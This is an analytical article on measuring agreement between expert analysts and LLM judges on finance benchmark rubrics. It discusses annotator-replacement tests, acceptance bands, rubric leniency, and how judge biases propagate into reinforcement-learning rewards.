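*FinAutoRubric* claims that every institution needs its own standard because firms work under different compliance rules, have access to different data, and define risk and admissible evidence differently. This is plausible, since a fund that pays for a private database can expect evidence that could not be required in a public benchmark. The claim also helps the paper's case for its own system, which lets institutions supply their own guidance.

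The paper neither tests the claim nor cites a study to support it. It describes its analysis of how the system allocates points as a check that the rubrics follow the current rules, not a test of adapting them to other guidance. A direct test would compare rubrics for the same questions based on guidance that two institutions wrote separately.

In the blind review, A, B and C disagree about how finely to divide the points even though they work for the same company, which is some evidence that experts within an institution vary. A firm that wants its own standard would have to settle such differences first, or its rubrics would reflect the views of whoever wrote the guidance.

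### What review by a second expert establishes

Most benchmark developers have one expert write a rubric and others review it. For BigFinanceBench, Wang and colleagues recruited 52 authors, mainly current and former investment bankers and private-equity investors, and 12 reviewers. Each question's author wrote the reference answer and the weighted rubric. A separate expert verified the answer and checked the rubric against the authoring rules, and the author revised the item until the two agreed. The review logs contain substantive comments or edits for 748 of the 928 items, or 81%.

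Reviewers commented on 81% of items, and review continued until the rubric's author and reviewer agreed. This shows that the reviewers took an active part and that a second professional was willing to accept each rubric, but not that the reviewer would have written the same one. Someone who starts from a finished draft will probably keep a reasonable criterion that they would not have thought of, and may not notice that another is missing. A reviewer who would have given the final answer 15 points might also accept 10. The final agreement also doesn't show how far apart the two started, and the comments could reflect disagreement about what matters or simply corrections to dates and rounding.

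*ICBCBench* used a similar process, but with at least three reviewers for each rubric instead of one. GPT-5.4 refined the experts' drafts before the review, and the organisers settled the final version. Several reviewers can catch more mistakes than one, but they all worked from the same draft.

Review can fail too, since an experienced analyst can evidently approve a rubric for sensible reasons and still miss a wrong calculation in it. *FinAutoRubric* reports errors in 3 of the 45 expert rubrics in its blind review. One rubric, from BigFinanceBench, concerned the profit of Shake Shack's restaurants before head-office costs but included changes in administrative and pre-opening expenses, which that measure excludes. Another stated that revenue had fallen in two divisions of Intel when it had risen in both. A and C noticed all three errors, while B mentioned none of them and preferred the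 expert rubric for Shake Shack because of its weighting.

The Agentic Analyst claims a higher error rate, with problems in 12% of BigFinanceBench's 50 public questions, or six questions. According to the newsletter, reference answers contradicted their own inputs, and in one calculation a fund's managers received more than the fund had earned. The post does not list the six questions, so readers cannot check the count from it. The Shake Shack error makes the claim more believable but does not confirm the rate. Even if all six problems are real, a sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate from about 6% to 24% in the full benchmark, assuming the public questions are typical of the rest.

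The newsletter published much more detail about Samaya's FrontierFinance, reporting faults in 163 of the 220 rubrics. Some are plain errors, such as a rubric that requires a company's sales when the question is about its volumes. Others are one analyst's choices presented as facts. Of the 199 criteria for a question about Norwegian Cruise Line, 191 reproduce a single debt model, so an analyst who built a different but defensible model would fail nearly all of them. The 163 include both kinds of fault, and only the plain errors have a correction that every analyst should accept.

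Two LLMs checked 73 of the rubrics the author had flagged, mixed with 20 he had judged sound, without seeing his labels. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73 and in 5 of the 20. They agreed much less about whether a fault would make a correct answer fail. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that verdict for 54 of the flagged rubrics and Claude Opus 5 for 29, with 26 in common (kappa of about 0.23). Some of this disagreement came from unstable verdicts. In a second run on 20 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated its verdict on only 11, while Claude repeated 19.

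## How to measure expert–expert and judge–expert agreement together

The comparisons of judges with experts described so far lack information needed to interpret them, such as repeat marks from the experts and a record of how each expert invests. A single study could provide this information if several experts and the judge graded the same reports under the same conditions.

### The study step by step

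This design uses 40 memos and six senior analysts: two value investors, two growth investors and two credit analysts. It is crossed, meaning every analyst grades every memo.

1. Before anyone grades, the developer writes down the rubric, the judge's instructions and the planned analysis. Any tuning of the judge uses other memos.
2. Each analyst declares a style. From a one-page fact sheet on each company, the analyst then records a thesis, stating whether the deal looks worth doing at the proposed price and which discount rate would suit it.
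3. The developer plants two errors in each of 20 memos, such as a revenue figure that contradicts the accounts. Someone outside the panel confirms that each one really is an error.
4. An assistant removes anything that would reveal which person or model wrote a memo, and puts the memos in a different random order for each analyst.
5. Each analyst gives every memo an overall grade out of 100 and then marks 20 yes-or-no criteria, without seeing anyone else's marks.
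6. The judge grades the same 40 memos from the same material, starting afresh with each one.
7. At least four weeks later, all six analysts and the judge grade ten of the memos again, without access to their earlier marks.

The analysts do 240 gradings in the first round and 60 in the second, for a total of 300. If each grading takes an hour, each analyst would work for about 50 hours.

Analysts record their own thesis before reading the memo, because otherwise they might take it from the memo. They then give the overall grade before grading the individual criteria, because an analyst who had just marked six criteria as failed might lower the overall grade to match.

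The planted errors are the only part of the study with known answers, so they can reveal a mistake that all the graders share. Their results should be reported separately from the main agreement figures, because obvious errors make the memos differ more in quality, which would raise agreement on everything else.

### What 300 gradings can estimate

The table shows how precise some of the results would be. The estimates are invented, and the intervals assume that grades follow bell curves.

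| Quantity | Information available | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two analysts' overall grades | 40 memos | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
| Typical change in a grade between occasions, all analysts | 60 regradings | 5 points | 4.2 to 6.1 |
| The same for one analyst | 10 regradings | 5 points | 3.5 to 8.8 |
| Spread in severity between analysts | 6 analysts | 6 points | 3.7 to 14.7 |
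| Share of planted errors the judge finds | 40 errors | 80% | 65% to 90% |

The study would measure the panel's consistency fairly well, but it could not show which analyst is the most consistent. It would give only a rough estimate of how much senior analysts in general differ in severity. Adding memos would hardly improve that estimate, because the number of analysts limits its precision.

Six analysts form 15 pairs, of which 3 share a style and 12 do not. Each analyst belongs to a third of the pairs in each group (1 of 3 and 4 of 12), so one careless analyst lowers the average agreement in both groups by about the same amount.

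Even so, the design is too small to establish that style causes disagreement. There are only 15 ways to sort six people into three pairs. Even if the three real pairs agreed more closely than any other arrangement, shuffling the style labels would match that result one time in 15, or 6.7%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Using three analysts per style, nine in all, would allow 280 arrangements but require 450 gradings. If the nine analysts instead graded 25 memos and regraded eight of them, the total would be 297. This second plan is better for a developer who mainly wants to learn about style, although it gives less precise results for each pair of analysts.

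### Analysing the marks

The developer should first report agreement on each criterion and on the overall grade. For each criterion, the report should give separate agreement figures for passes and fails alongside kappa. If only 4 of the 40 memos fail a criterion, changing the grade on one of them can change kappa a lot. Grouping criteria into facts, assumptions and conclusions before the study starts gives more stable figures.

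The regradings and the shared styles allow a finer split of the variance than was possible in earlier studies. Suppose that, after adjusting for severity, analysts' grades vary around each memo's average with a variance of 40. If 15 of this comes from changes between one grading and the next, lasting reactions account for the other 25. If the deviations of two analysts with the same style have a covariance of 10, and those of analysts with different styles are unrelated, then shared style accounts for 10 of that 25 and personal reactions for the remaining 15. This last split is the least certain because it depends on only three pairs of people.

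The recorded theses also make it possible to check whether analysts' opinions of a deal affect marks that should not depend on them. This is happening if analysts who would turn a deal down also fail its memo on "the projected balance sheet balances".

Intervals for all these results should reflect the choice of both memos and graders. A bootstrap does this by drawing thousands of new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result for each. Each sample should contain 40 memos and six analysts, and should keep all the marks on a memo together because they are related. Even a correlation of 0.1 between marks on two criteria of the same memo would make the 800 marks that one analyst gives in the first round of grading worth about 276 independent ones for estimating an average.

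Resampling only the memos can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose the judge's grades average 4 points above the panel's, the gap has a standard deviation of 8 points across memos, and the analysts' severity has a standard deviation of 6 points. Resampling memos alone gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the judge looks lenient. Resampling analysts as well widens the margin to about 5.4 points, so another panel might have graded as generously as the judge.

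The method is harder to use with small panels. A round that draws the same analyst twice must not compare that analyst with themselves. If the rounds draw analysts separately within each style, half of the draws for a two-person style contain one person twice, so they have no within-style pair. It is more honest to report the figures for the three within-style pairs individually.

### Comparing the judge with a left-out analyst

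A fair comparison measures the judge and an analyst against the same marks. The developer leaves out one analyst, measures how often that analyst's marks match those of the other five, and then measures how often the judge's marks match those of the same five. The developer repeats this for each analyst and averages the results to get one figure for analysts and one for the judge. Neither figure includes a grader's agreement with their own marks, and both rely on comparison marks with the same amount of error. The developer should use a single run of the judge, because an average of several runs contains less random error than one grading by an analyst.

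This comparison still favours a judge that sides with the larger camp. Suppose everyone agrees on 80% of criteria. On the other 20%, the two growth investors always give the opposite mark to the four value and credit analysts, and the judge always sides with the four.

| Analyst left out | That analyst's agreement with the other five | Judge's agreement with the same five |
|---|---|---|
| Each value or credit analyst | 92% | 92% |
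| Each growth investor | 84% | 96% |
| Average over all six | 89% | 93% |

The judge appears four points better than an analyst on average agreement. Yet it agrees with the growth investors on only 80% of criteria, while they agree with each other on all of them. A growth fund that relied on the averages would choose a judge that disagrees with it on every disputed criterion. The developer should publish the judge's agreement with each analyst next to the averages.

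### The alternative annotator test

The left-out comparison has no threshold for how large a difference should count. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a yes-or-no test meant to decide whether an LLM can replace human annotators.

The test leaves out each expert in turn and compares the judge with that expert on every item. The winner is whichever of the two matches more of the remaining experts on yes-or-no marks, or has the smaller root-mean-square distance from them on grades. For example, if a judge gives a memo 69, the left-out analyst gives it 58, and the other five analysts give it 60, 64, 66, 70 and 70, the judge's distance is 4.8 points and the left-out analyst's is 8.9, so the judge wins. A tie counts as a win for both.

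Let $\rho^{J}_j$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as expert $j$, and $\rho^{H}_j$ the share on which expert $j$ does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats expert $j$ if the data reject the hypothesis

$$\rho^{J}_j \le \rho^{H}_j - \varepsilon$$

in a paired t-test, after a correction for running one test per expert. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the experts.

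The allowance $\varepsilon$ represents the saving from using a machine. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other trained people and 0.1 for crowd workers. In a very large study with an allowance of 0.2 and no ties, a judge that won only 42% of contests would pass. A pass therefore means the judge is not much worse than an expert, which may be enough for a developer saving 50 hours of an analyst's time.

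The same rule is strict in a small study. With 40 memos, six analysts and no ties, the judge would need to win on about 24 memos against at least three of the analysts. A judge as good as the analysts would win on about 20 and usually fail. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, and in their results LLMs often pass within that range, partly because ties on short scales reduce the noise. Counting each analyst's 800 yes-or-no marks as separate items would not solve the problem, because the t-test assumes that items are independent, and the 20 marks for one memo are related.

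The result also depends heavily on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. Across ten datasets, almost every LLM that Calderon and colleagues tried passed when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. A developer who set $\varepsilon$ after seeing the data could therefore choose whether an LLM passed.

Ties cause another problem when one mark dominates. In a set of news summaries, 89% of the experts' majority scores for consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral-v3, a small LLM that also gave mostly fives, passed the test for consistency, although its scores across all the qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. If most memos meet most criteria, a judge that marks every criterion as met could also pass. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels, so that such a judge is penalized more for missing the unmet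 criteria.

The test assumes that the rest of the panel is a good substitute for the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge which always gives the panel's majority mark never loses a contest. In the example of the growth investors, that judge contradicts them on every disputed criterion. If the whole panel overlooks that the profits include a warehouse sale, the best possible judge by this test overlooks it too.

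They also describe a version for a single trusted expert. A fund whose senior partner sets the standard could test whether the judge or a junior analyst comes closer to the partner's marks. The test is easier for the judge to pass when the junior analysts are weak, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

### A later version of the test

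The alternative annotator test requires the same people to mark every item, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test* and compare the new method with the old one. They include all three inventors of the original test, so the paper is not an independent check.

The new test draws many bootstrap samples of the items. In each sample, it picks three human marks per item, replaces one of them with the LLM's mark, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. With three marks per item, the LLM passes if, in at least 95% of samples,

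$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}})$$

If the human alpha is 0.62, replacing one person in three may therefore lower it by up to 0.038.

Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who sometimes gave a wrong label, so they knew whether the simulated LLM was more accurate than the annotators. With 200 items, the new test accepted a better LLM 98% of the time and a worse one less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, it accepted the better LLM 88% of the time. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, it accepted better LLMs more often than the original test did. Tasks with only two labels needed more items, which is a problem for a study with 40 memos and yes-or-no criteria.

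One real dataset, of labelled photographs, had known answers to check the test against. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But each photograph has one right answer, so this does not show how the test performs on questions that don't, such as the choice of a discount rate.

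Across 20 datasets and 18 LLMs, 71 of 201 pairings passed with a standard prompt. The number rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted a pairing as a pass if any of up to five prompting techniques succeeded. Some of that rise could be luck, since more attempts give more chances to pass. A developer should choose the prompt on one set of memos and run the test on another.

Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller allowance when people agree less, but in the newer test the allowance grows with disagreement, from 0.038 at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.08 at an alpha of 0.20. In the simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of the alphas that Hirota and colleagues found for business ideas were below 0.1, so a pass there would have meant little.

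Omar and colleagues also simulated two groups of annotators with different views. An LLM that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They suggest running the test within each group when every group's view matters. On chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four LLMs passed with all the raters pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

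The same procedure could test a judge within each investment style, but it needs at least three marks per memo from analysts of that style. The six-analyst design has only two analysts per style, which is another reason to prefer nine. Even with nine, a pass would apply only to that panel, not to value investors in general, because the test resamples memos and marks but doesn't treat the analysts as a sample of the wider profession.

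### When more than one mark is acceptable

Both tests treat each expert's mark as the expert's whole opinion. An analyst who marks Alder's 9% discount rate unreasonable may think a colleague could fairly mark it reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have several correct ratings. They distinguish a forced choice, where the grader must pick one mark, from a response set, which contains every mark the grader considers reasonable.

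Suppose 20% of analysts accept only "met" for the discount rate, 20% accept only "not met", and 60% accept either. When forced to pick one, those who accept either cautiously choose "not met" 80% of the time. "Not met" then receives 20% + 48%, or 68% of the forced marks, and becomes the consensus label.

Suppose one judge, over repeated runs on this criterion, has exactly the same mix of response sets as the analysts, but gives the memo the benefit of the doubt and picks "met" 68% of the time. Another judge accepts only "not met". The second judge matches the consensus every time, while the first matches it only 32% of the time, even though 80% of analysts would have accepted "met".

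Guerdan and colleagues describe how such marks arise with the equation

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the mix of response sets that graders would give after careful thought, $E$ describes how lapses of attention change those sets, and $F$ describes how graders pick one mark from a set. $O$ is the resulting mix of forced marks. Forced marks alone don't determine $\theta^*$, because the same 68% would appear if 68% of analysts accepted only "not met" and the rest accepted only "met".

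The method then compares judges by the decisions they lead to. A developer might treat a criterion as met if at least half of the analysts would accept "met". Decision consistency is the share of items on which the judge's ratings and the human ratings lead to the same decision, and the developer picks the judge with the highest value. In the example, only the first judge leads to the same decision as the analysts. If the aim is to estimate what share of memos meet a criterion, the developer instead picks the judge whose estimate is closest to the human one. These rules rank the candidate judges but don't show whether the best one is good enough to use.

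Guerdan and colleagues applied this approach to five commercial LLMs that rated online comments for toxicity. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. The difference could be smaller or larger for investment memos, depending on how many criteria have two defensible marks and whether judges and analysts tend to choose different marks in those cases.

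For simplicity, the equation assumes that graders with the same considered opinion are equally likely to make a slip, and that graders with the same response set pick from it in the same way. Senior analysts would often break the second assumption, since whenever both marks seem fair, a severe analyst may choose "not met" and a lenient one may choose "met".

The crossed study could avoid relying on it by collecting both kinds of answer. After each forced mark, the analyst would tick a box if the other mark is also defensible. This would take little extra time and show how each analyst resolves doubt. Some analysts might tick the box to avoid a hard decision, as a growth investor might on a criterion about debt. The planted errors offer a check on this, because if the revenue figure contradicts the accounts, an analyst who calls both marks defensible has not read carefully.

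### Agreement among judges only

Experts are expensive, so a developer may check several LLM judges against each other instead. Chang and colleagues tested the limits of this approach in a study of cryptocurrency trades. Four AI systems wrote 1,000 ordinary rationales (short reasons for a trade), and three LLM judges scored them from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

The researchers fixed their rules before scoring. They could publish a result if the average weighted kappa between the judges was at least 0.4, could report only a problem with the method if it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and had to stop the analysis if it was lower. The judges' overall kappa was 0.717, and five of the six dimensions also passed the 0.4 threshold. The sixth, awareness of the portfolio's constraints, had a kappa of 0.202, just inside the middle range.

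Because the researchers fixed the thresholds beforehand, they could not adjust them to suit the results, but the thresholds were still inexact. The 95% interval for constraint awareness ran from 0.179 to 0.226, so a slightly different sample could have moved that dimension from the middle category to the lowest.

The three judges agreed closely on scores but not on rankings. All of them put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, but they ordered the other three systems differently, and the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The average scores of those three systems were within 0.03 points of each other, so Chang and colleagues declined to rank them.

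They also wrote two kinds of test rationale. Fifty were long, confident and wrong, and fifty were correct but at most 60 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The judges gave the wrong ones an average of 1.44 and the short, correct ones 1.54, compared with 4.35 for ordinary rationales. Leaving out any judge from the same family as the system that wrote a rationale made no difference, so the penalty for short rationales did not come from one company's model.

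Chang and colleagues describe the penalty as a threshold near 60 tokens, but their other figures suggest that length alone did not cause it. Gemini's ordinary rationales were also under 60 tokens 84% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5's. If shortness lowered scores by 2.81 points, Gemini's average would have been more than two points below GPT-5.5's, but the two differed by only 0.009. The test rationales also contained no hedging, which could have lowered their scores on the handling of uncertainty, one of the six dimensions. If the total is a simple average, that dimension could account for at most 0.67 points of the penalty. Something else about the test rationales, perhaps missing reasoning steps, must explain most of it.

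The judges' agreement did not reveal the problem, whatever its cause. Judges can agree because they all recognised good work, or because they were trained on similar text, used the same vague rubric and took the same shortcut. If three judges all give a sound but brief memo 1.5 out of 5, they agree perfectly even though the score is too low.

A clearer rubric can change what judges reward. Chang and colleagues rewrote the scale for constraint awareness so that the top mark required explicit arithmetic on cash, position size and borrowing. When one judge, GPT-5.5, rescored 120 rationales, the average fell by 0.42 points and Qwen3 replaced Claude as the highest-scoring system. The researchers did not repeat this with the full panel, so it is unclear whether the new wording would raise agreement.

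### Experts as another instrument

Chang and colleagues regard a panel of experts as another fallible measure, since investors may prefer polished writing, follow their firm's habits or undervalue a short argument. On this view, disagreement between judges and experts doesn't show which of them is wrong.

The crossed study can test the experts as well as the judge. The regradings measure the experts' consistency, and the planted errors show what they miss. Shortened versions of a few memos, with the same facts and reasoning, would show whether analysts also mark down brief work.

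Despite this argument, a human standard is still necessary. Chang and colleagues could count the low scores for short rationales as a fault only because they had already decided that those rationales were correct. People also wrote the rubric and chose the thresholds. And if a memo is meant to help an investment committee decide, its quality depends partly on whether the members find it useful. Judges that agreed with each other but not with any investor would be of little use to the committee.

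Some checks use people's own work instead of their opinions of other people's work. Lu and colleagues tested their grading by the order of participants' scores, in which senior analysts came first and students last. They also confirmed that their accepted ranges for judgment-based values included real analysts' figures they had held out and excluded figures they had deliberately shifted. A judge or panel that could not tell students' work from senior analysts' would have a serious fault, however well its members agreed. But such a test is easy to pass, because large differences in skill are much easier to detect than the difference between two competent memos.

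When a criterion can be checked against the accounts, the planted errors show whether to trust the analysts or the judge, and the judge may be more reliable. Other criteria, such as the choice of discount rate, depend on judgment. The study's only standard for these is the panel's opinion, so the developer has to state which analysts it came from.

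## Scoring and training a model when experts differ

A developer who has measured how much the experts disagree still needs a single score for each report, or a single reward for each answer in training. The usual options are to drop the disputed criteria, accept a range of values, accept more than one conclusion, or follow one person's or firm's standard. Each option makes scores more consistent but has a drawback.

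### Keeping only the criteria that graders apply alike

Luan and colleagues started with 14,450 yes-or-no criteria, which LLMs had written after reading ten products' reports on each of 104 questions. Three LLM judges marked every report. A criterion passed the first filter only if the judges agreed on all ten reports for its question, which left 3,687 criteria, or 26%. A second filter removed every criterion that all ten reports met or all ten failed, because such a criterion can't distinguish between the products. The final set had 2,600 criteria, or 18% of the original.

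The second filter removed 1,087 criteria. All ten reports met 1,056 of them and failed the other 31. Removing these criteria widened the gap between the best and worst product from 26 to 36 percentage points and left the order of the products unchanged. Few criteria were failed by every report, probably because the LLMs wrote the criteria from the reports and so would rarely include an analysis that no product had attempted. Criteria written this way can be used to compare existing products, but they reveal little about what all the products lack.

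The first filter depends on agreement among LLM judges, not experts. When the judges were unanimous on a single mark, the three analysts were also unanimous 83% of the time. If their splits fell at random, the analysts would agree on all ten reports for only about 16% of the surviving criteria. The true share is probably higher, because splits tend to recur on the same criteria. Luan and colleagues call the final set "gold", but explain that this means reproducible and informative, not proven correct.

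The paper does not report which kinds of criteria survived. Criteria about insight probably survived less often, because one judge's repeated marks varied most on insight and least on following instructions. A small difference in disagreement on each report becomes a large difference in survival when a criterion has to pass on ten reports. The three judges disagreed on 15% of single marks. If that rate varied between kinds of criteria in the same proportions as the repeated marks did, and each report were an independent trial, 16% of insight criteria and 29% of instruction criteria would survive. The same method predicts that 19% of all criteria would survive, but 26% did, so it overestimates the losses.

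On the Alder rubric, the two analysts disagreed only about whether the recommendation follows from the valuation and the risks. If the developer drops that criterion, both analysts give the memo the same score, 4 points out of 6, but that score leaves out the question that matters most to an investment committee.

The paper ranks the products on the 3,687 and the 2,600 criteria but not on the original 14,450, so it is unclear whether removing disputed criteria changed which product came first. A developer could avoid this problem by reporting the disputed criteria as a separate score instead of deleting them. Leaving out any one of the three judges barely changed the ranking.

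### Accepting the range that professionals use

For some quantities, GAUGE, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built from their professional workbooks, gives full marks to any value inside a band. A company's discount rate is inside the band if it is within 3.74 percentage points of the rate in a professional's workbook for that company and between the 10th and 90th percentiles for the industry. The first limit is 3.74 points because 90% of pairs of analysts differed by that much or less. A rate outside the band by up to half the band's width earns 60 points out of 100, and anything further away earns none.

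For Alder, the memo's 9% would allow rates from 5.26% to 12.74%. If packaging companies' rates mostly run from 7.5% to 11.5%, that narrower range becomes the band. The analyst who chose 10.47% would then get full marks, and so would analysts who chose 7.5% and 11.5%, although those two rates value an Alder share at $54.17 and $22.79.

Lu and colleagues tested how well the industry ranges separate real values from wrong ones. They took professionals' figures for companies not used to set the range, then created wrong values by moving each figure up and down by twice the typical gap between two analysts. The table combines the results for six assumptions, including the discount rate and beta.

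| Range of the industry's values | Real values accepted | Shifted values rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 25th to 75th percentile | 56% | 90% |
| 20th to 80th percentile | 66% | 85% |
| 15th to 85th percentile | 73% | 78% |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 81% | 66% |

The 81% in the last row is expected because a range that covers the middle 80% of an industry should include about 80% of new values from the same industry. It shows that the held-out companies resemble the others, but not that the range is a good test of judgment. The rejection rates are more informative, and they are low for small errors. The discount rate range rejected 18% of real rates and only 29% of rates that were off by one typical gap, or 1.47 points, so it does little to distinguish errors of that size from normal practice.

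GAUGE also relies on individual analysts more than its argument suggests. Only two of its 56 items use bands. The second covers valuation ratios, such as share price to earnings, and gives full marks to answers within 20% of the ratios in one analyst's workbook. In the audit of independent valuations, the median gap between two analysts' share prices was 25%. If those analysts had forecast the same earnings, each would have missed full marks more than half the time when graded against the other's workbook. Another item compares forecast profit margins with one analyst's hidden figure and gives full marks to answers within 1.5 percentage points or 8% of it.

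The bands also don't test how a model reached its number. A model could report the industry's median discount rate for every company and usually get full marks without having studied any of them. When Lu and colleagues gave an agent tables of typical assumptions for each industry, its score for valuation judgment rose by 4.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 6.7). They accept that a value inside the band is defensible, because professionals use such values, but not necessarily correct. A second criterion requiring evidence for the chosen rate would cover part of what the band misses.

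### Accepting any well-supported conclusion

*FinAutoRubric* treats part of a task as a matter of judgment if more than one well-supported conclusion could satisfy it. "Should the fund buy Alder?" is such a question, and a range of numbers can't describe its acceptable answers. For these parts, an LLM writes down what the conclusion must cover, what evidence and reasoning the answer needs, which alternative conclusions are acceptable, and which factual errors disqualify an answer. The conclusion is worth 6/13 of the points, and the evidence and reasoning together are worth the other 7/13.

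Suppose the question about Alder is worth 26 points, with 12 for the conclusion, 7 for evidence about demand and 7 for connecting that evidence to the price. A memo that argues for the deal and one that argues against it could both earn all 26.

The system treats disputed definitions similarly. Dayforce's adjusted operating profit was $410.5 million, or $320.4 million if capitalised software counts as a cost. If a question left the definition open, a rubric could accept either figure, but an answer would have to use the same definition for the profit and the profit margin. Accepting any figure between the two would be less strict, because it would allow $365 million, which neither definition produces.

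A plausible but weak argument can earn most of the points. Suppose a memo recommends buying Alder because online shopping has increased the demand for boxes. It cites a correct industry figure but never shows that Alder's customers sell online. It should lose the 7 points for reasoning, but it could keep the other 19 of the 26 points, or 73%. The list of disqualifying errors would not help, because every fact in the memo is right. A stricter rule would award the 12 points for the conclusion only if the reasoning also passed, which would leave the memo with 7 points.

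The published results are consistent with some leniency. Six AI models answered the 100 questions in the *FinAutoRubric* benchmark, and each scored highest on the judgment criteria. GPT-6 Astra, which came first overall, earned 86.5% of the points for judgment, 70.3% for numbers and 68.6% for other facts. GLM-5.3, which came last, earned 66.6%, 51.5% and 46.8%. The paper notes that judgment criteria accept any well-supported conclusion, while the others fix one value or method. It also cautions that the categories cover different sets of questions.

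GAUGE found the opposite pattern. All 24 agents that Lu and colleagues tested passed more of the mechanical items than of the judgment items, with a median gap of 26 percentage points. Senior analysts passed 92.5% of the mechanical items and 88.9% of the judgment items, so the judgment items were not much harder for people who knew the work. One benchmark requires researched answers and the other complete spreadsheets, so the contrast alone can't prove that *FinAutoRubric* is too generous. But it suggests that a model's apparent strength in judgment depends heavily on how the criteria are written.

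A developer could test for leniency by taking good answers and deleting only the reasoning that connects their facts to their conclusions. If the judges deduct only a few points, the rubric rewards conclusions that merely sound supported. *FinAutoRubric* reports that its rubrics often penalise answers with altered periods, scopes or assumptions, but those faults are different from missing reasoning.

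### Adopting one person's or one firm's standard

A developer can also have a model copy one expert's standard instead of a common one. Hirota and colleagues did this for business ideas by showing an LLM judge an expert's past scores. On most qualities, those scores predicted the expert's judgments better than other people's scores did. Judges given only the written rubric barely agreed with the experts on many of the qualities, so the rubric alone did not define the boundaries between scores.

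One idea took a patented method for customising screens and applied it to hospital record systems. The expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, as did the judge shown that expert's scores. A judge shown a mixture of other experts' scores gave it 4. Both judges described the idea as an extension that others had not fully explored, so they differed mainly in how much credit such an idea deserves. Hirota and colleagues warn that pooling experts' scores can move a judge towards a standard that none of the experts holds.

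Giving a model judge an expert's own scores does not always help it copy that expert. Giving them to GPT-5 mini raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.19 to 0.40 for need validity and from 0.05 to 0.26 for market size, but made no difference for innovativeness and lowered alpha from −0.03 to −0.12 for competitive advantage. Even 0.40 is too low for the judge to replace the expert in scoring individual ideas.

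Even a judge that copied an expert successfully would need a history of that expert's scores, and it would reproduce the expert's mistakes and severity along with any sound standards. Building a separate judge for each investor would also mean giving up a single ranking, because the value and growth investors' weights put the Alder and Birch memos in opposite orders. The developer would have to publish both results, which may be more useful to the funds than an average that suits neither.

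A firm can train a model on its own people's decisions. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes a model that Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, trained using Thinking Machines' service. The model performs six tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor or where the boilerplate in an email begins. It gave the same label as Bridgewater's investors 84.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.2% for the best general-purpose model the team tested with carefully written instructions. These are Bridgewater's own figures, and sorting documents is a much smaller task than grading a memo.

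One change to the task shows how a firm can separate its own taste from a wider standard. News of a small company's initial public offering is relevant to finance, but it does not interest Bridgewater's investors, who care more about the whole economy. The experts therefore replaced "relevant" with two labels, "relevant and interesting" and "relevant but uninteresting". The general-purpose models then did better. A fund that buys small companies might use the same labels but mark the article as interesting. Similarly, a memo rubric could have one item for whether evidence supports the growth forecast and another for whether the fund would act on it.

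Thinking Machines doesn't report how often two Bridgewater investors agree. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether 84.7% is close to the highest achievable result, or whether the firm's investors share a single standard that a model could learn. Analysts with the same employer can disagree, as the three in *FinAutoRubric* did.

### What training does with disagreement

Many forms of reinforcement learning compare each answer's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. Bridgewater's team used a method of this kind. Suppose a judge's reward for answer $i$ is

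$$r_i = q_i + s + \lambda x_i + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's quality, $s$ is the judge's severity, $x_i$ measures some feature such as length, $\lambda$ is how much the judge likes that feature, and $e_i$ is random error. Subtracting the average over the answers gives

$$r_i - \bar r = (q_i - \bar q) + \lambda\,(x_i - \bar x) + (e_i - \bar e)$$

Severity has canceled out. The random error averages out to zero over many prompts, but the judge's preference for the feature does not, because it pushes in the same direction every time.

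Suppose a model can write short or long memos, and the short ones are 2 points better out of 100. The judge's random error on each memo has a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how often the average reward would favour short memos, first for a judge with only random error and then for one that also gives long memos 3 extra points.

| Pairs of memos graded | Random error only | Random error and a taste for length |
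|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 92% | 24% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |

More grading makes training favor the better memos when grading errors are purely random, but if the grading also favors longer memos, more of it makes training favor the worse memos more and more reliably.

Random error still does some harm, because it weakens the criteria that are hardest to mark. If a judge marks a criterion wrongly 30% of the time, memos that meet it pass 70% of the time and memos that don't meet it pass 30% of the time. That gap is 40 percentage points instead of 100, so the criterion has only 40% of its intended effect on the average reward. On the Alder rubric, the recommendation would then count for 1.6 points instead of 4. If the judge marked the evidence for growth wrongly only 5% of the time, that criterion would keep 1.8 of its 2 points and count for more than the recommendation.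 A developer may therefore train a model mainly on facts, even with a rubric that gives most of its points to judgment.

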